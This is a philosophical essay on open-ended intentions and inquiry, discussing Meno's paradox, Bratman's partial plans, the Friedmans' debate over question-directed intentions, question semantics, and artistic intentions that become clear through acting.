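# Intentions that guide a search without specifying what it will find

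## Searching for what cannot yet be described

An open-ended intention specifies where or how to look, or what would count as success, but not which result the search will find. Three searches show how much or how little a searcher's intention can contain.

A woman who has lost her keys knows exactly which object she wants but not where it is. A chemist is going through several thousand compounds in the hope that one of them kills a particular bacterium. She doesn't know which compound she is looking for, or whether any of them will work, but she can test each one by putting it on a dish where the bacterium is growing and seeing whether the growth dies back. A biologist has broken open some cells by a new method and wants to see what the resulting extract will do. She will warm it, spin it and add things to it, with no object in mind and no test that a result has to pass.

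The woman looking for the keys has fixed an object, and the chemist has fixed a test, which many different objects or none might pass. An intention can also fix a question while its holder has no idea what the answer will look like. Friedman, in *Intentions and Inquiry*, calls an intention to answer a question a question-directed intention. Finally, an intention can fix only a procedure to carry out or a region to look in, as when the biologist plans to spend the next month breaking open particular cells in a particular way. In practice, searches combine these elements. The woman also searches a region (the house), and the chemist also follows a procedure (left to right along the shelf), but the biologist has little besides a procedure and a region.

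### Intentions and partial plans

Intentions differ from desires in that they have to fit together into a plan. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but knows there isn't time for both. It is rational to want both but not to intend both. Bratman calls an agent's intentions weakly consistent if they could all go into one plan without contradiction. They are strongly consistent, relative to the agent's beliefs, if they could all go into a plan that is also consistent with those beliefs. Rational intentions should normally be strongly consistent, while desires don't have to meet either standard.

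Intending also differs from predicting. Someone who predicts that she will be home by six, and isn't, has made a mistaken prediction, but if she intended to be home by six and dawdled, the fault lies in what she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* recounts that Elizabeth Anscombe borrowed a phrase from Aristotle for this, "the mistake is in the performance". The distinction is less clear than this example suggests. According to the same encyclopedia's *Intention* (2009), many philosophers hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, and H. P. Grice pointed out that it is peculiar to say one intends to do something but might not do it. On that view, it is hard to see how the chemist can intend to find her compound, since she would be foolish to believe that she will, though she can still intend to test the whole shelf.

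In an example of Bratman's, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game requires him to steer a missile into a target, and he knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible, because it raises his chance of hitting one. Suppose he hits the first target through skill. He surely hit it intentionally. But if he intended to hit it, then by symmetry he also intended to hit the second, which would have been irrational because he knew he could not hit both. Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally while intending only something else, in this case giving each game a try. Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies intention-like states. One alternative is to accept that the man intended to hit each target, and hold that other considerations can outweigh the demand for consistent intentions. If Bratman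 is right, a searcher may be able to find something on purpose without having intended to find that thing. This helps the biologist less than the chemist, though, because Bratman's player could see both targets before he fired.

Bratman (1987) later treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which commit the agent to an aim and leave details for later. In Friedman's everyday case, he intends to go to the supermarket later but has not decided on a route. Even so, he has stopped deliberating about whether to go. He needs a route, and he is open to criticism if he has not picked one when the time comes. If he also plans to meet a friend at five, he can rule out any route that would keep him out until six before he compares the others. Bratman tentatively suggests that a plan could be represented abstractly as a partial function from circumstances to actions. The function gives an action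 for some circumstances and nothing yet for others, and filling in the plan means extending the function.

The supermarket plan specifies the destination but not the route. Plans usually develop this way, with the end settled first and the means later. Such partial plans show that an intention can be binding while incomplete, but not that it can be incomplete about its own end, as the biologist's seems to be. There is an old argument that it cannot.

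### Meno's paradox

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates and Meno have tried several times to say what virtue is, and failed. Socrates proposes that they go on looking together. Meno asks how. In the translation that Oklahoma State University's *Unit 3* reprints, he wants to know how Socrates will enquire into something he does not know, what he will put forward as the subject of the enquiry, and, if he does find what he wants, how he will ever know "that this is the thing which you did not know". Socrates turns these questions into a dilemma: nobody can enquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, or into what he does not know, because he does not know what he is to enquire about. Put together, the two speeches give an argument:

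1. A searcher either knows what she is looking for or does not know it.
2. If she knows it, the search is pointless, because she already has what the search would give her.
3. If she does not know it, she could not recognise it when she came upon it.
4. A search cannot succeed if the searcher could not recognise what she is looking for.
5. So every search is either pointless or bound to fail.

Socrates replies that the soul is immortal and has already seen everything, so what people call learning is really recollection. He later admits that he is not altogether confident of all this, but he is ready to fight for the claim that people are better and braver if they believe they ought to enquire. *Meno's Paradox in Context* (Ebrey 2014) treats that claim as the main point of the reply and recollection as subordinate to it.

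Ebrey also argues that Meno has a narrower and better complaint than the numbered argument suggests. Socrates counts as "not knowing at all" anyone who cannot give a definition, so the paradox applies to Meno even though he has plenty of beliefs about virtue, and not only to someone whose mind is blank on the subject, as an influential reading has it. Socrates wants a single thing that explains why all the virtues are virtues, and he holds that nobody can know what virtue is like, or know any part of it, before knowing what it is. Together these requirements leave Meno no clue by which to recognise the right definition. Most searches are easier, since a person who has lost his keys knows them when he sees them, and someone looking for a geometrical proof knows which result he has to prove and how proofs go. Ebrey contrasts such cases with a search for "my nephew's favourite thing to play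 with". Someone with only that description could be holding the thing and not know it, because a description can be true of exactly one object without helping anyone recognise it.

### How far a known test helps

The example of the lost keys counts against premise 2. "Knowing what she is looking for" can mean knowing which object it is or knowing where it is, and the search is pointless only if she knows where it is. The premise has nevertheless had serious defenders. Michael Polanyi revived the paradox in the 1960s and took it to show that scientists must rely on tacit knowing, which is knowledge they are aware of but cannot make explicit. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that the paradox can be resolved without appealing to tacit knowing. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, agreed with Bradie that the mistake is the claim that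 there is no problem if you know what you are looking for. He thought Bradie had only given an example, so he set out to describe the general conditions under which the claim fails. Simon's answer is based on the difference between describing a solution and having a way to produce it. For example, a builder can have a complete blueprint without knowing the steps needed to build what it shows.

The chemist's case gives a reason to doubt premise 3. She can find out whether each compound on the shelf passes her test, but she does not yet know of any particular compound that does. She can therefore recognise what she is looking for without knowing beforehand which compound it is. She has "a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution" and a mechanical way of applying it, which Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists first among the marks of a well-structured problem.

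The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the same reply in terms of partial ignorance. A six-year-old who knows only the first letter of a word gets nothing from a spelling dictionary, and neither does a perfect speller. A ten-year-old knows enough to narrow down where to look. He also knows that if the dictionary spells the month after January "February", then "February" is the right spelling. Looking the word up confirms the "if" part, and the rest follows logically. Similarly, the chemist knows that if the growth around a compound dies back, the compound is one she wants.

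Even for the chemist, a test settles only part of what Meno asked. He also wanted to know what Socrates would propose, and Ebrey points out that merely making proposals is easy. One could go on forever suggesting that virtue is putting on a hat or clapping one's hands. The searcher needs some reason to think that her proposals will eventually include the right one. The chemist deals with this crudely, by having a limited number of compounds to test. If none of them works, she can learn that from the test, but not what to try next.

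The reply from known tests does not help the biologist. She cannot write down a conditional like the chemist's, because the "if" part would have to describe what the extract does, which she does not know. Premise 3 seems true of her, because there was no particular thing she was looking for, so nothing she sees could strike her as that thing. If her search can succeed, then, premise 4 must be false, and her success cannot consist in matching a find to a target she set beforehand. Premise 1 is also doubtful, because it assumes that there is something she is looking for, which she either knows or does not know.

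Crediting her with a very general test, such as "anything interesting", does not rescue the reply, because it raises the same problem as the nephew's toy. "Anything I did not expect" is a better test, because she can compare what happens with what she predicted, but far too many things pass it. A contaminated flask is unexpected, and so is the reading of a broken thermometer. She has to judge which surprises deserve another week, without a rule she could have stated in advance. Horace Walpole's word "serendipity" covers some of the finds that people make this way, but it does not explain how anyone could have been looking for them.

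Giving up premise 4 also creates a problem. If the biologist did not specify what would count as success, it is unclear what would count as failure, or what makes her month in the laboratory a search rather than just pottering about. The extract is therefore the hard case, which the later sections examine.

### When a description misleads

A description of the result would not necessarily leave the biologist better off, as an example in the *Meno* shows. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and asks a slave boy who has never learned geometry for the side of a square with twice the area, which is eight square feet. The boy first doubles the side to four feet, but that gives sixteen square feet. He then tries three feet, which gives nine, and says that he does not know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals enclose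 a tilted square. This square contains half of each original square, or two square feet from each, so its area is eight square feet. Its side is the diagonal of the original square, which is √(2² + 2²) = √8, or about 2.83 feet.

"Twice as large" was an accurate description and a good test, because the boy could see at once that areas of sixteen and nine were wrong. But it was a poor guide to where to look. It led him to double the line to four feet, and then to try three. No whole number or fraction of feet is exactly right, because √8 is irrational. Three feet gave an area only one away from eight, but the boy was no closer to thinking of the diagonal than he had been at four. Search algorithms that reward closeness to a target can get stuck in a similar way.

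## Intending to answer a question

The biologist has no object in mind and no test that a result must pass, but she may still have a question. In his Intention Account of Inquiry, published in the journal *Mind* in 2025, Daniel Friedman holds that an intention to answer a question makes someone an inquirer. On this view, her month in the laboratory would be an inquiry if she had a question and acted on an intention to answer it.

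### The form of the intention

A question-directed intention contains a question, a kind of attitude, and a plan to form that attitude towards some proposition that completely answers the question. Suppose a woman intends to find out who owned her house in 1900. She plans to come to believe of some person that they owned it then. She has no name in mind and doesn't need one, because the plan only requires her to reach some answer.

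The attitude must be what Friedman calls a settled attitude. Someone who has a settled attitude towards an answer is committed to its truth and takes herself to be entitled to rely on it in later thought and action. Belief, acceptance, knowledge, understanding and certainty all qualify, but hunches and moderate confidence do not. The intention determines which of these attitudes will end the inquiry. Friedman answers the objection that this is too elaborate for someone who just wants to know about her house by saying that people need only grasp the content of their intentions tacitly. Friedman adds that the choice of attitude makes little difference early on, because the evidence she needs to believe an answer is usually evidence she would also need to know it. Someone who intends to believe an answer may still stop too soon, and other people can criticise her for not having looked at enough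 records.

Friedman's account rests on two claims. According to Intention-Sufficiency, someone who acts on a question-directed intention is inquiring into the question for as long as she keeps the intention and it guides her. She doesn't have to be investigating at every moment, so a physicist is still inquiring into a particle's mass while she eats lunch. According to Intention-Exhaustivity, the only attitudes that make someone an inquirer are question-directed intentions, either alone or together with attitudes such as curiosity.

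The woman's intention constrains her in the same ways whoever the owner was. Like Friedman's plan to go to the supermarket, it rules out conflicting plans and requires her to find the means. If this Saturday is the archive's last day before it closes for good, she can't also plan to spend it at the seaside. Under Friedman's principle about means, Take a Means, rationality requires someone to intend a step if she intends an end, believes that the step is necessary for it, and believes that she will take the step only if she intends to. So if the woman isn't willing to go to the archive, she has to give up either the question or one of those beliefs. She is also under a general pressure not to revise her intentions constantly. She shouldn't drop the house for the history of the parish church merely because the church register is lying open on the desk.

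### Whether wondering is enough

Friedman's main opponent, Jane Friedman, agrees with him in *Inquiry and Belief* (2019) that inquiry needs an aim. An actor preparing for a role could follow a detective around all day and knock on the same doors without caring who robbed the bank. In her view, he wouldn't be inquiring, because he would lack an interrogative attitude, an attitude directed at a question, such as curiosity, wondering, contemplation or deliberation. She doesn't think these attitudes are just desires to know. If finding out what was in a box would kill you instantly, you might be deeply curious about its contents and still very much not want to know them.

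Daniel Friedman attributes to Jane Friedman the further claim that having an interrogative attitude is sufficient for inquiring. Her *Inquiry and Belief* contains only the claim that every inquirer must have one, and leaves open what else inquiry takes. But Pautz (2015), in *Comments on Jane Friedman, "Inquiry and Belief"*, was responding to an account on which someone inquires "just in case" (if and only if) she has such an attitude, and Daniel Friedman finds the same view elsewhere in Jane Friedman's work.

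He argues that wondering about a question isn't enough for inquiring into it. His example is a daydreamer who idly wonders about the charges of subatomic particles but has no plans to learn anything about them. If wondering were enough, the daydreamer would be inquiring into the same matter as a physicist who has made it her life's work. The result looks worse when combined with one of the norms of inquiry, which Jane Friedman calls zetetic norms in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*. Under this norm, anyone who wants to figure out a question ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. People wonder about dozens of things in a single daydream and do nothing about nearly all of them, so they would be irrational in nearly every case.

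Jane Friedman's defenders can reply that inquiry is a broad category, with physicists at the centre and daydreamers at the margin. Daniel Friedman doesn't really try to refute this. He says his account would still do the important job of picking out the serious inquirers. Other people need to know who they are to decide whom to consult, collaborate with or fund. That seems fair, but it makes this part of the dispute largely about how widely to use the word "inquiry".

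Daniel Friedman's case of the disenchanted scientist is meant to show that interrogative attitudes aren't necessary either. Her employer has assigned her a question, and she runs the experiments competently but without any curiosity or wonder about the result. She is surely inquiring, and he thinks only her intention can explain why. The case is less decisive than it looks, because he stipulates that she has no interrogative attitude. Jane Friedman says that her list of these attitudes is incomplete and that they share the aim of resolving a question. The scientist has that aim even though she is bored. On this reading, the two philosophers agree that the scientist has the relevant state of mind and disagree about whether to call it an intention.

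Two of Jane Friedman's cases test whether the intention to answer a question is too easy to have. In one, Detective Morse has shot a doctor and is assigned to investigate the murder. He interviews witnesses and takes notes, but only pretends to inquire. In the other, he behaves the same way because an old enemy has planted false memories that make him believe he is the murderer. Daniel Friedman agrees that neither Morse is inquiring, because both intend to look like inquirers while covering up a crime. If either came close to conclusive evidence, he would hide it, whereas a real inquirer would collect it.

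That test fails in another version of the case, which Jane Friedman gives in a footnote. In this version, Morse is corrupt and knows who the killer is because his gangster friends have told him. He can't admit this to his partner, but he badly wants the killer convicted, so he would collect the conclusive evidence as eagerly as any honest detective. A better test might be whether he would follow up good evidence against somebody else, since an honest detective would and he wouldn't. Even so, he seems to be disqualified simply because he already has the answer.

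### Inquiring into what one has settled

Jane Friedman argues that one ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it, a norm she calls Don't Believe and Inquire. The norm would explain why it sounds odd to say "The door is open, but I wonder whether it is". It forbids only the combination, so someone who breaks it could comply by giving up either the belief or the inquiry. The norm resembles the second premise of Meno's argument, that a search is pointless for someone who already knows, except that breaking the norm is irrational rather than pointless.

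The obvious difficulty for this norm is double-checking. In an example that Daniel Friedman takes from the philosopher Arianna Falbo, a surgeon, Evelyn, knows she must remove a patient's left kidney, but checks the chart once more before the operation to be absolutely sure. She is inquiring into something she already knows, and this seems reasonable. Jane Friedman replies that a fully rational double-checker gives up her belief before she reopens the question. But it is hard to accept that Evelyn must stop believing it is the left kidney before she can check the chart. Other defenders of the norm say that she is inquiring into a new question, such as whether she can find further evidence. Elise Woodard objects that this reply tends to attribute to people questions they aren't clearly asking.

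In Daniel Friedman's version, it is irrational to intend to settle a question by forming a particular attitude towards an answer if you already have that attitude. He derives this from a general rule against intending an end you think you have already achieved. A president who had just been sworn in would break that rule by intending to become president. Evelyn already knows which kidney it is, but because so much is at stake, she now intends to settle the same question by becoming certain. She isn't certain yet, so she doesn't violate Friedman's requirement.

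This is neater than changing the question, but it may be too convenient, because any double-checker can escape criticism if we credit her with a more demanding attitude. Friedman allows that double-checking is irrational when someone inquires into the same question again with the same intention. But to apply that verdict, we need some way to tell which attitude the double-checker intended, other than the fact that she went back to look.

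The general rule also differs from the norm, because the rule concerns what someone takes herself to have achieved, while the norm concerns the attitude she actually has. In another of the counterexamples, Kinga wonders whether her door is locked because she doesn't realise that she knows it is. She has the attitude without taking herself to have it, so the rule doesn't apply to her. Friedman accepts this, but thinks that it would still be better for Kinga not to inquire, and that her failure of self-knowledge may at most excuse her.

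An open-ended search can have a definite stopping point before anyone knows the answer. The woman can stop when she believes something that answers her question, but this assumes she can tell what would answer it.

### Questions as sets of answers

Linguists and logicians commonly explain what a question means by saying what would answer it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, C. L. Hamblin proposed in 1973 that a question denotes the set of propositions that are its possible answers. On his theory, if Paul and Nina are the only people who might come to dinner, "Who is coming?" denotes the set {Paul is coming, Nina is coming}.

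Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof proposed in 1984 to use exhaustive answers instead, which say of everyone whether they are coming. There are four of these:

1. Neither Paul nor Nina is coming.
2. Only Paul is coming.
3. Only Nina is coming.
4. Both are coming.

Exactly one of the four answers is true in each possible world, so together they form what mathematicians call a partition of the possible worlds. "Paul is coming" is now only a partial answer, because it rules out 1 and 3 but doesn't decide between 2 and 4. Each additional possible guest doubles the number of exhaustive answers, so *n* possible guests give 2ⁿ answers, or 1,024 for ten.

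The chemist's question has the same form. If she has 3,000 compounds and asks which of them kill the bacterium, there are 2³⁰⁰⁰ exhaustive answers, including that none do. She could never write them all out, but she knows how to construct any one of them, and each test eliminates half of those that remain. After 3,000 tests, one is left. Her intention leaves the result open in the sense that it doesn't favour any of these answers, but the result must be one of them.

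An inquirer may set bounds in this way without being able to think of the answers. *Wondering and Epistemic Desires* discusses Jane Friedman's argument that someone could grasp the question of what caused the Big Bang without having a concept of anything that could be the cause. She only has to grasp "*x* caused the Big Bang", with a gap where the cause should go. The paper's reply is that she can still think of partial answers, for example that the cause was something compatible with what we already know about the universe. Aristotle could wonder about the origin of the cosmos, though he had no way to think about quantum fluctuations. If someone had taught him modern physics, he would presumably have accepted that a quantum fluctuation was a possible answer to the question he had been asking.

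This supports Daniel Friedman's position. If Aristotle intended to answer his question, he intended to believe some answer, which could be one he couldn't yet conceive of. The question determines what counts as an answer, whether or not the inquirer can think of all the possibilities.

Sometimes, however, an inquirer finds something outside the range of answers her question allows. Suppose the biologist asks which substance in the extract turned it cloudy, and discovers that the tube was dirty. Her question presupposed that some substance in the extract was responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a reply that denies such a presupposition a corrective answer, and most theorists don't count it as a direct answer. So the Intention Account, read literally, implies that she hasn't done what she intended, although she has found out what she needed to know and has good reason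 to stop.

### "What is going on here?"

A father who hears a crash and finds two children standing over a broken lamp may ask, "What is going on here?" He wants to know who broke it and how, and perhaps who started it. The situation makes clear which differences matter to him, so his question fits the model well enough.

The biologist can use the same words to ask about her extract, but nothing in her situation determines the possible answers as the broken lamp does. If she had a list of twenty features, each of which the extract might have or lack, her question would have 2²⁰ complete answers, a little over a million, and would be as legitimate as the chemist's. But she has no such list. She could count every feature of the extract, down to the position of each molecule, but then a complete answer would have to state all of them, and she could never finish. If she instead counted any truth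 about the extract as an answer, "it is wet" would be enough, and she would have an answer before she began. Daniel Friedman's norm against intending what one takes oneself to have achieved would then even make it irrational for her to continue.

Friedman could reply that the account requires only a rough sense of what success would be, and that intentions can start vague and gain detail later. But an agent with an ordinary partial plan already has an end and fills in the means. The biologist would have to fill in which question she was asking, and until she did, the account would give no way to tell whether she had answered it.

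Her aim may instead be more modest. *Wondering and Epistemic Desires* argues that anyone who wonders about a question wants at least to improve her epistemic position on it, which may mean only understanding it better. Buckareff (2023), in *The Constitutive Aim of Inquiry*, holds that inquiry as such aims at understanding and can end without settling anything. In his example, a historian wants to know how far a particular man was responsible for the 1886 Haymarket Square bombing in Chicago, and spends a day in the archive trying to establish where the police were standing. The day can go well even though the larger question remains open.

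An intention to understand the extract better fits what the biologist is doing, but she could hardly fail to fulfill it. Whatever she does to the extract, she will learn something about it, if only that spinning it for an hour makes no visible difference. The historian can tell which documents bring him closer to an answer because he knows from his larger question what to look for, but the biologist has no such question.

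The biologist has committed a month to her procedure and turned down other work for it, so she doesn't belong at the margin with the daydreamer, who has a good question but no commitment to answering it. She has to order her reagents before she runs out, and she would be open to criticism if she changed her procedure every morning. Her intention guides her in all the ways that Friedman describes, but it fixes a procedure rather than a question. If the extract turns cloudy when she warms it, she can ask why, and from then on she has a question-directed intention like anyone else's. The account doesn't explain how she got from the procedure to the question.

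## Intentions that become definite while acting

A question-directed intention needs a question, and the biologist has none for much of her month. Some philosophers, usually using examples from art, hold that a person can act intentionally before her aim has clear content, and can find out what she is aiming at by working towards it.

### Craft and art

In *The Principles of Art* (1938), the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued that a craftsman knows precisely what he wants to make before he makes it. By this standard, someone who sets out to make a table measuring somewhere between two feet by four and three feet by six is no craftsman. If a person made stainless steel without knowing beforehand what he was going to make, that would be an accident. The craftsman plans by working back from the end to the means, then carries out the means to reach the end.

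Art doesn't have to be planned in advance. Collingwood imagines a poet who makes up verses while out walking. A line comes into his head, then another, and he alters them until he likes them. He may have vaguely thought a walk would help him compose, but he had no specifications for the poem. Similarly, a sculptor playing about with clay finds it turning into a little dancing man under his fingers. Collingwood allows that works made with no plan at all may all be trifling, and that the greatest works may always involve some planning. He also warns against treating the lack of a plan as a force in its own right and calling it inspiration.

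Unlike the sculptor, who wasn't after anything, the poet rejects lines, so there must be something the lines fail to do. According to Collingwood, an artist is trying to express an emotion, but at first he knows only that he feels something. He finds out what it is by expressing it. His effort has a direction, but he can't work out the means from the end, because the end is not "something foreseen and preconceived". A joiner's measurements could in principle fit another table, but the artist wants to get this particular feeling clear, and a similar one won't do. Collingwood infers that no artist, as an artist, can set out to write a tragedy, since he would have to know which emotion he was going to express before he had expressed it.

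That conclusion is hard to accept, and the view doesn't depend on it. An artist can know that she is writing a tragedy and still have much to find out about what she is trying to do. Murayama (2023), in *意図を明確化するとはどういうことか* ("What is it to clarify an intention?"), collects descriptions of this from philosophers and from researchers who have interviewed artists. In an interview study by Mace and Ward, some works grew from a vague concept or feeling, and others from something fairly clear, perhaps an image. Such interviews are good evidence of how making art seems to the artist, but they can't rule out that she had a definite aim all along without noticing it.

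### Aims that change with the work

The American pragmatist John Dewey thought that ordinary purposes also take shape in the course of acting. He called them ends-in-view, meaning foreseen results that a person uses to direct what she is doing now. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he suggests that people threw things and shot before they had targets. They noticed the results, began to think of throwing in terms of them, and then set up targets to make throwing more effective and meaningful. On this view, a target is a tool for organising an activity already going on, and like any tool it may need replacing. In *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey describes an aim as a tentative sketch. Acting on it usually reveals conditions the agent had overlooked, and she then has to add to the aim or take something away.

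In *Reconstructing Rationality*, Dorstewitz (2008) applies this to town planning. He uses Dewey to criticise a model of planning that he calls "linear instrumental rationality" and the picture of agency he thinks it rests on, which he traces to Hume. He illustrates his alternative with two cases of land-use planning in Germany's Ruhr region.

Dewey's point is weaker than Collingwood's, because an aim can be open to revision and still be perfectly clear at every stage. Suppose a woman starts to dig a pond, hits rock a foot down, and decides to make a rockery instead. Her aim has changed because of what she found, as Dewey describes, but at any point she could have told a neighbour what she was doing.

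Stuart Hampshire's *Thought and Action* (1959) separates having a clear intention from being able to describe it. In a passage that Murayama discusses, Hampshire observes that someone can honestly misdescribe what she intends without being confused in practice. She shows that her intention is clear by recognising when things are going against it. She may even see something that fits her description exactly and truthfully say that it isn't what she intended. Clients do this with architects' designs, and people do it with AI-generated pictures that match their requests.

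Murayama takes two tests of a clear intention from this passage: whether the agent can identify and describe what she intends, and whether she can notice that her action is going well or badly. Collingwood's poet fails the first test but passes the second. Hampshire's own case doesn't show that an intention can lack clear content, though, because the person he describes has a clear intention and merely reports it wrongly.

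### Acting on a problem

Dyck (2024), in *Inquiry in Action*, defends the stronger claim that acting intentionally does not require an intention whose content is clear beforehand. He argues that some intentions do not at first provide necessary conditions for performing the action, and that the agent discovers at least some of those conditions while performing it. By contrast, someone who intends to make a cup of instant coffee knows before she starts that she will have failed if there is no coffee in the cup at the end.

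Dyck uses the term "problem-oriented agency" for cases in which an agent acts in relation to a problem that they cannot at first represent adequately. Murayama gives an example that fits this description well, though not in connection with Dyck. The artist Patricia Townsend had a striking and somewhat anxious experience at Morecambe Bay, on the north-west coast of England, but could not say why it mattered to her. She set about giving it form by trying out different arrangements of her material, which she judged partly by criteria she was aware of and partly by whether they "felt right". She could learn from each attempt something about what the work had to do, and so change what she tried next.

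A person has a problem of this kind before she has a question. Unlike the chemist, Townsend had no range of possible answers to choose from. *Framed and framing inquiry* similarly distinguishes "framed" inquiries, in which the inquirer takes a set of concepts for granted, from "framing" inquiries, in which she has to create, revise or extend concepts to deal with the problem at all. A person who can't yet represent her problem adequately may have to do some framing before she has a question she can answer.

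Dyck's denial is more plausible if it allows that Townsend's intention provides some necessary conditions, such as that the work must have to do with what happened at the bay, and leaves others for her to discover. If the intention provided none, it would be compatible with anything she did next, and she could have fulfilled it by washing the car. The weaker claim is still substantial, because the missing conditions concern what would count as success and not only how to bring it about.

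Dyck also argues that a perfectly rational action on a determinate intention can fall short of full agency if the agent isn't sensitive to "potentially transformative feedback" while carrying it out. Suppose a man writing a speech for his father's funeral plans to go through his father's achievements in order. As he writes, he keeps finding that he doesn't want to say these sentences, though they are true, because he wants to talk about how little he knew his father. If he treats this as a distraction, he may finish the speech efficiently and exactly as planned, but he will have lacked that sensitivity to feedback.

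Many philosophers of action already require sensitivity to feedback, but they mean feedback that keeps a movement on course for a fixed result. Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, yet he didn't drop the man intentionally. One common diagnosis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that his hands weren't responding to what needed doing, because they would have moved the same way if the rope had been stickier. The man writing the speech does respond to this kind of feedback, since he corrects his sentences as he goes, but he ignores feedback that might change the result he is aiming at.

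One obvious objection is that people often decide things so that they won't reconsider them. A man who has given up drinking has good reason not to treat an evening in the pub as fresh information about what he wants. He is not a counterexample, because Dyck claims only that insensitive action *can* fall short, but we still need a way to distinguish his case from the son's. Perhaps it matters that the drinker knew what the pub would be like and decided in advance how to respond. The son had not foreseen what writing the speech would bring up, so his plan can't have taken account of it.

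### Vague ends and how to specify them

Aristotle said that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). He argued that anyone choosing between several means has to weigh how far each would make her sacrifice other things she cares about, so she is deliberating about her ends. David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), thought that Aristotle's phrase "what contributes to" an end covers more than causes. Often a person's difficulty is deciding what would count as an adequate and practicable version of what she wants, rather than finding out what will bring it about. Someone who wants an entertaining evening, for example, has to decide what an entertaining evening would be.

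Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) develops this into a theory of specification. Roughly, one end specifies another if it adds relevant detail about what to do, or when, where or how to do it, and anything that satisfies the more detailed end would also satisfy the original. For example, the end of spending the evening enjoying a good concert specifies the end of having an entertaining evening, because every evening spent that way is entertaining, though not every entertaining evening includes a concert.

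Dyck's account differs from specification in two ways. First, the woman could have had an entertaining evening just as well by going out to dinner with amusing friends. The concert becomes a requirement only because she settles on it, which she can do from her sofa. Dyck's agent discovers conditions on the action she is already engaged in, which she can find only by engaging in it. Second, specification has to stay within the original end. Richardson also allows people to revise their ends, but he treats that as something other than specifying them. An agent whose problem resists representation may find that her first description was wrong altogether, as when she begins by thinking that her picture is about the sea and discovers that the sea has to come out.

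Sergio Tenenbaum describes another way an end can be indefinite. In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), he argues that the ends people pursue over long periods are typically indeterminate. Someone writing a book, for example, has no exact number of days to finish it in and no exact number of pages to fill. No single afternoon off will stop her from finishing, but enough of them will. So she can fail over the course of a year through her own irrationality, even though there was no particular afternoon when she should have worked instead.

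Tenenbaum's writer may know what book she is writing, even though her end is vague at the edges. It can stay vague, since she could finish the book without learning how many more afternoons she could have taken off. In Dyck's cases, the agent is unclear about what she is trying to do and must become clearer to succeed. The two also ask different questions, Tenenbaum about what it is to pursue an indefinite end rationally, and Dyck about how much content an intention needs before anyone can act on it.

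Tenenbaum's and Dyck's theories can both apply to a single writer. In a preface quoted by Murayama, Charles Taylor says that his book took him far too many years, partly because for a long time he wasn't clear what he wanted to say. Tenenbaum's theory applies to the years of work, and Dyck's to the uncertainty about what to say. As Murayama points out, Taylor's end itself was unclear. He was therefore doing more than filling in a partial plan, whereas someone who intends to go to the supermarket already has a clear end and only has to pick a route.

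### What makes a step a mistake

If an agent can't say what she is aiming at, it is hard to see how any step she takes could be a mistake, or in what sense she is in control. Murayama takes a version of this puzzle from the philosopher Vincent Tomas. A rifleman knows he wants a bullet in the middle of the target, and he adjusts his aim to get it. A poet can't measure his attempts against the finished poem in this way, because he doesn't have it in mind while he is composing. Bashō had to have his haiku about the summer grass in mind before he could copy it out, but by then the creative work was over. Yet the composing doesn't seem to have been out of his control.

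Someone can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. In another of Davidson's examples, a man presses hard on a stack of paper and carbon sheets to make ten copies of a letter, not knowing whether the tenth is coming through. If it does, he has made ten copies intentionally. But he still has to know that he is trying to make ten copies, as Alvarez and Ridley (2017) point out in *Acting for Aesthetic Reasons*. Because he already knows what would count as success, the example doesn't help explain intentions that become definite while acting.

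They turn instead to Elizabeth Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of what they are intentionally doing. Anscombe thought that people have this knowledge without observation. A man opening a window doesn't have to watch himself to find out that he is opening it. In her example of a mistake in performance, a man buys margarine when his shopping list says "butter". He can't correct the mistake by changing the list, whereas a detective who was following him and wrote down "butter" should correct his record.

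The shopper has a list, so it is easy to say what makes a purchase a mistake. Alvarez and Ridley hold that an artist can have a standard without a list. In their view, practical knowledge is primarily an ability, which people show most basically by guiding and correcting what they do. An artist who rejects one attempt after another and recognises the right one when it comes has shown that she knows her end, even if she could never have written instructions for reaching it. They add that she can say as much about her end as she can about why an attempt fails. If she judges that a line is too thick, she knows that her end calls for a thinner one. If she can say only that it isn't quite right, all she can say about her end is that she wants to make something good.

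Anscombe claimed that practical knowledge doesn't rest on observation. Alvarez and Ridley set this claim aside, but it raises a difficulty for them. Anscombe held that if someone knows only by observation that her action has a certain feature, she isn't doing it intentionally under that description. A painter has to look at the canvas, and if she learns what she was trying to do by seeing the finished picture, then by Anscombe's standard she seems not to have intended it.

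The best reply is that looking gives the painter only part of what she needs. Anyone can see from the canvas that the line is thick, but only she can judge that it isn't what she was after, and she doesn't infer this from watching herself. Still, Anscombe could write "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut and know what she was writing. A painter with her eyes shut would know that she was painting, and perhaps that she was trying to get the bay right, but she would know much less about the line. She has less practical knowledge of what she is doing than Anscombe has, and she gains more of it as she works.

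In answer to Tomas's puzzle, Murayama argues that an artist can control her work by judging each step critically, even if she can't state her intention. Tomas himself said that an artist feels something like a kick when she goes wrong. Similarly, someone putting a new thought into words may hear her own sentence and take it back because it isn't what she meant. Murayama describes this as knowing how rather than knowing that. The artist is skilled at telling whether her action is going well, and she can use this skill before she can put her aim into words. Her rejections also give her knowledge she can report, at first only about what her aim was not. As they accumulate, her intention gradually becomes clearer.

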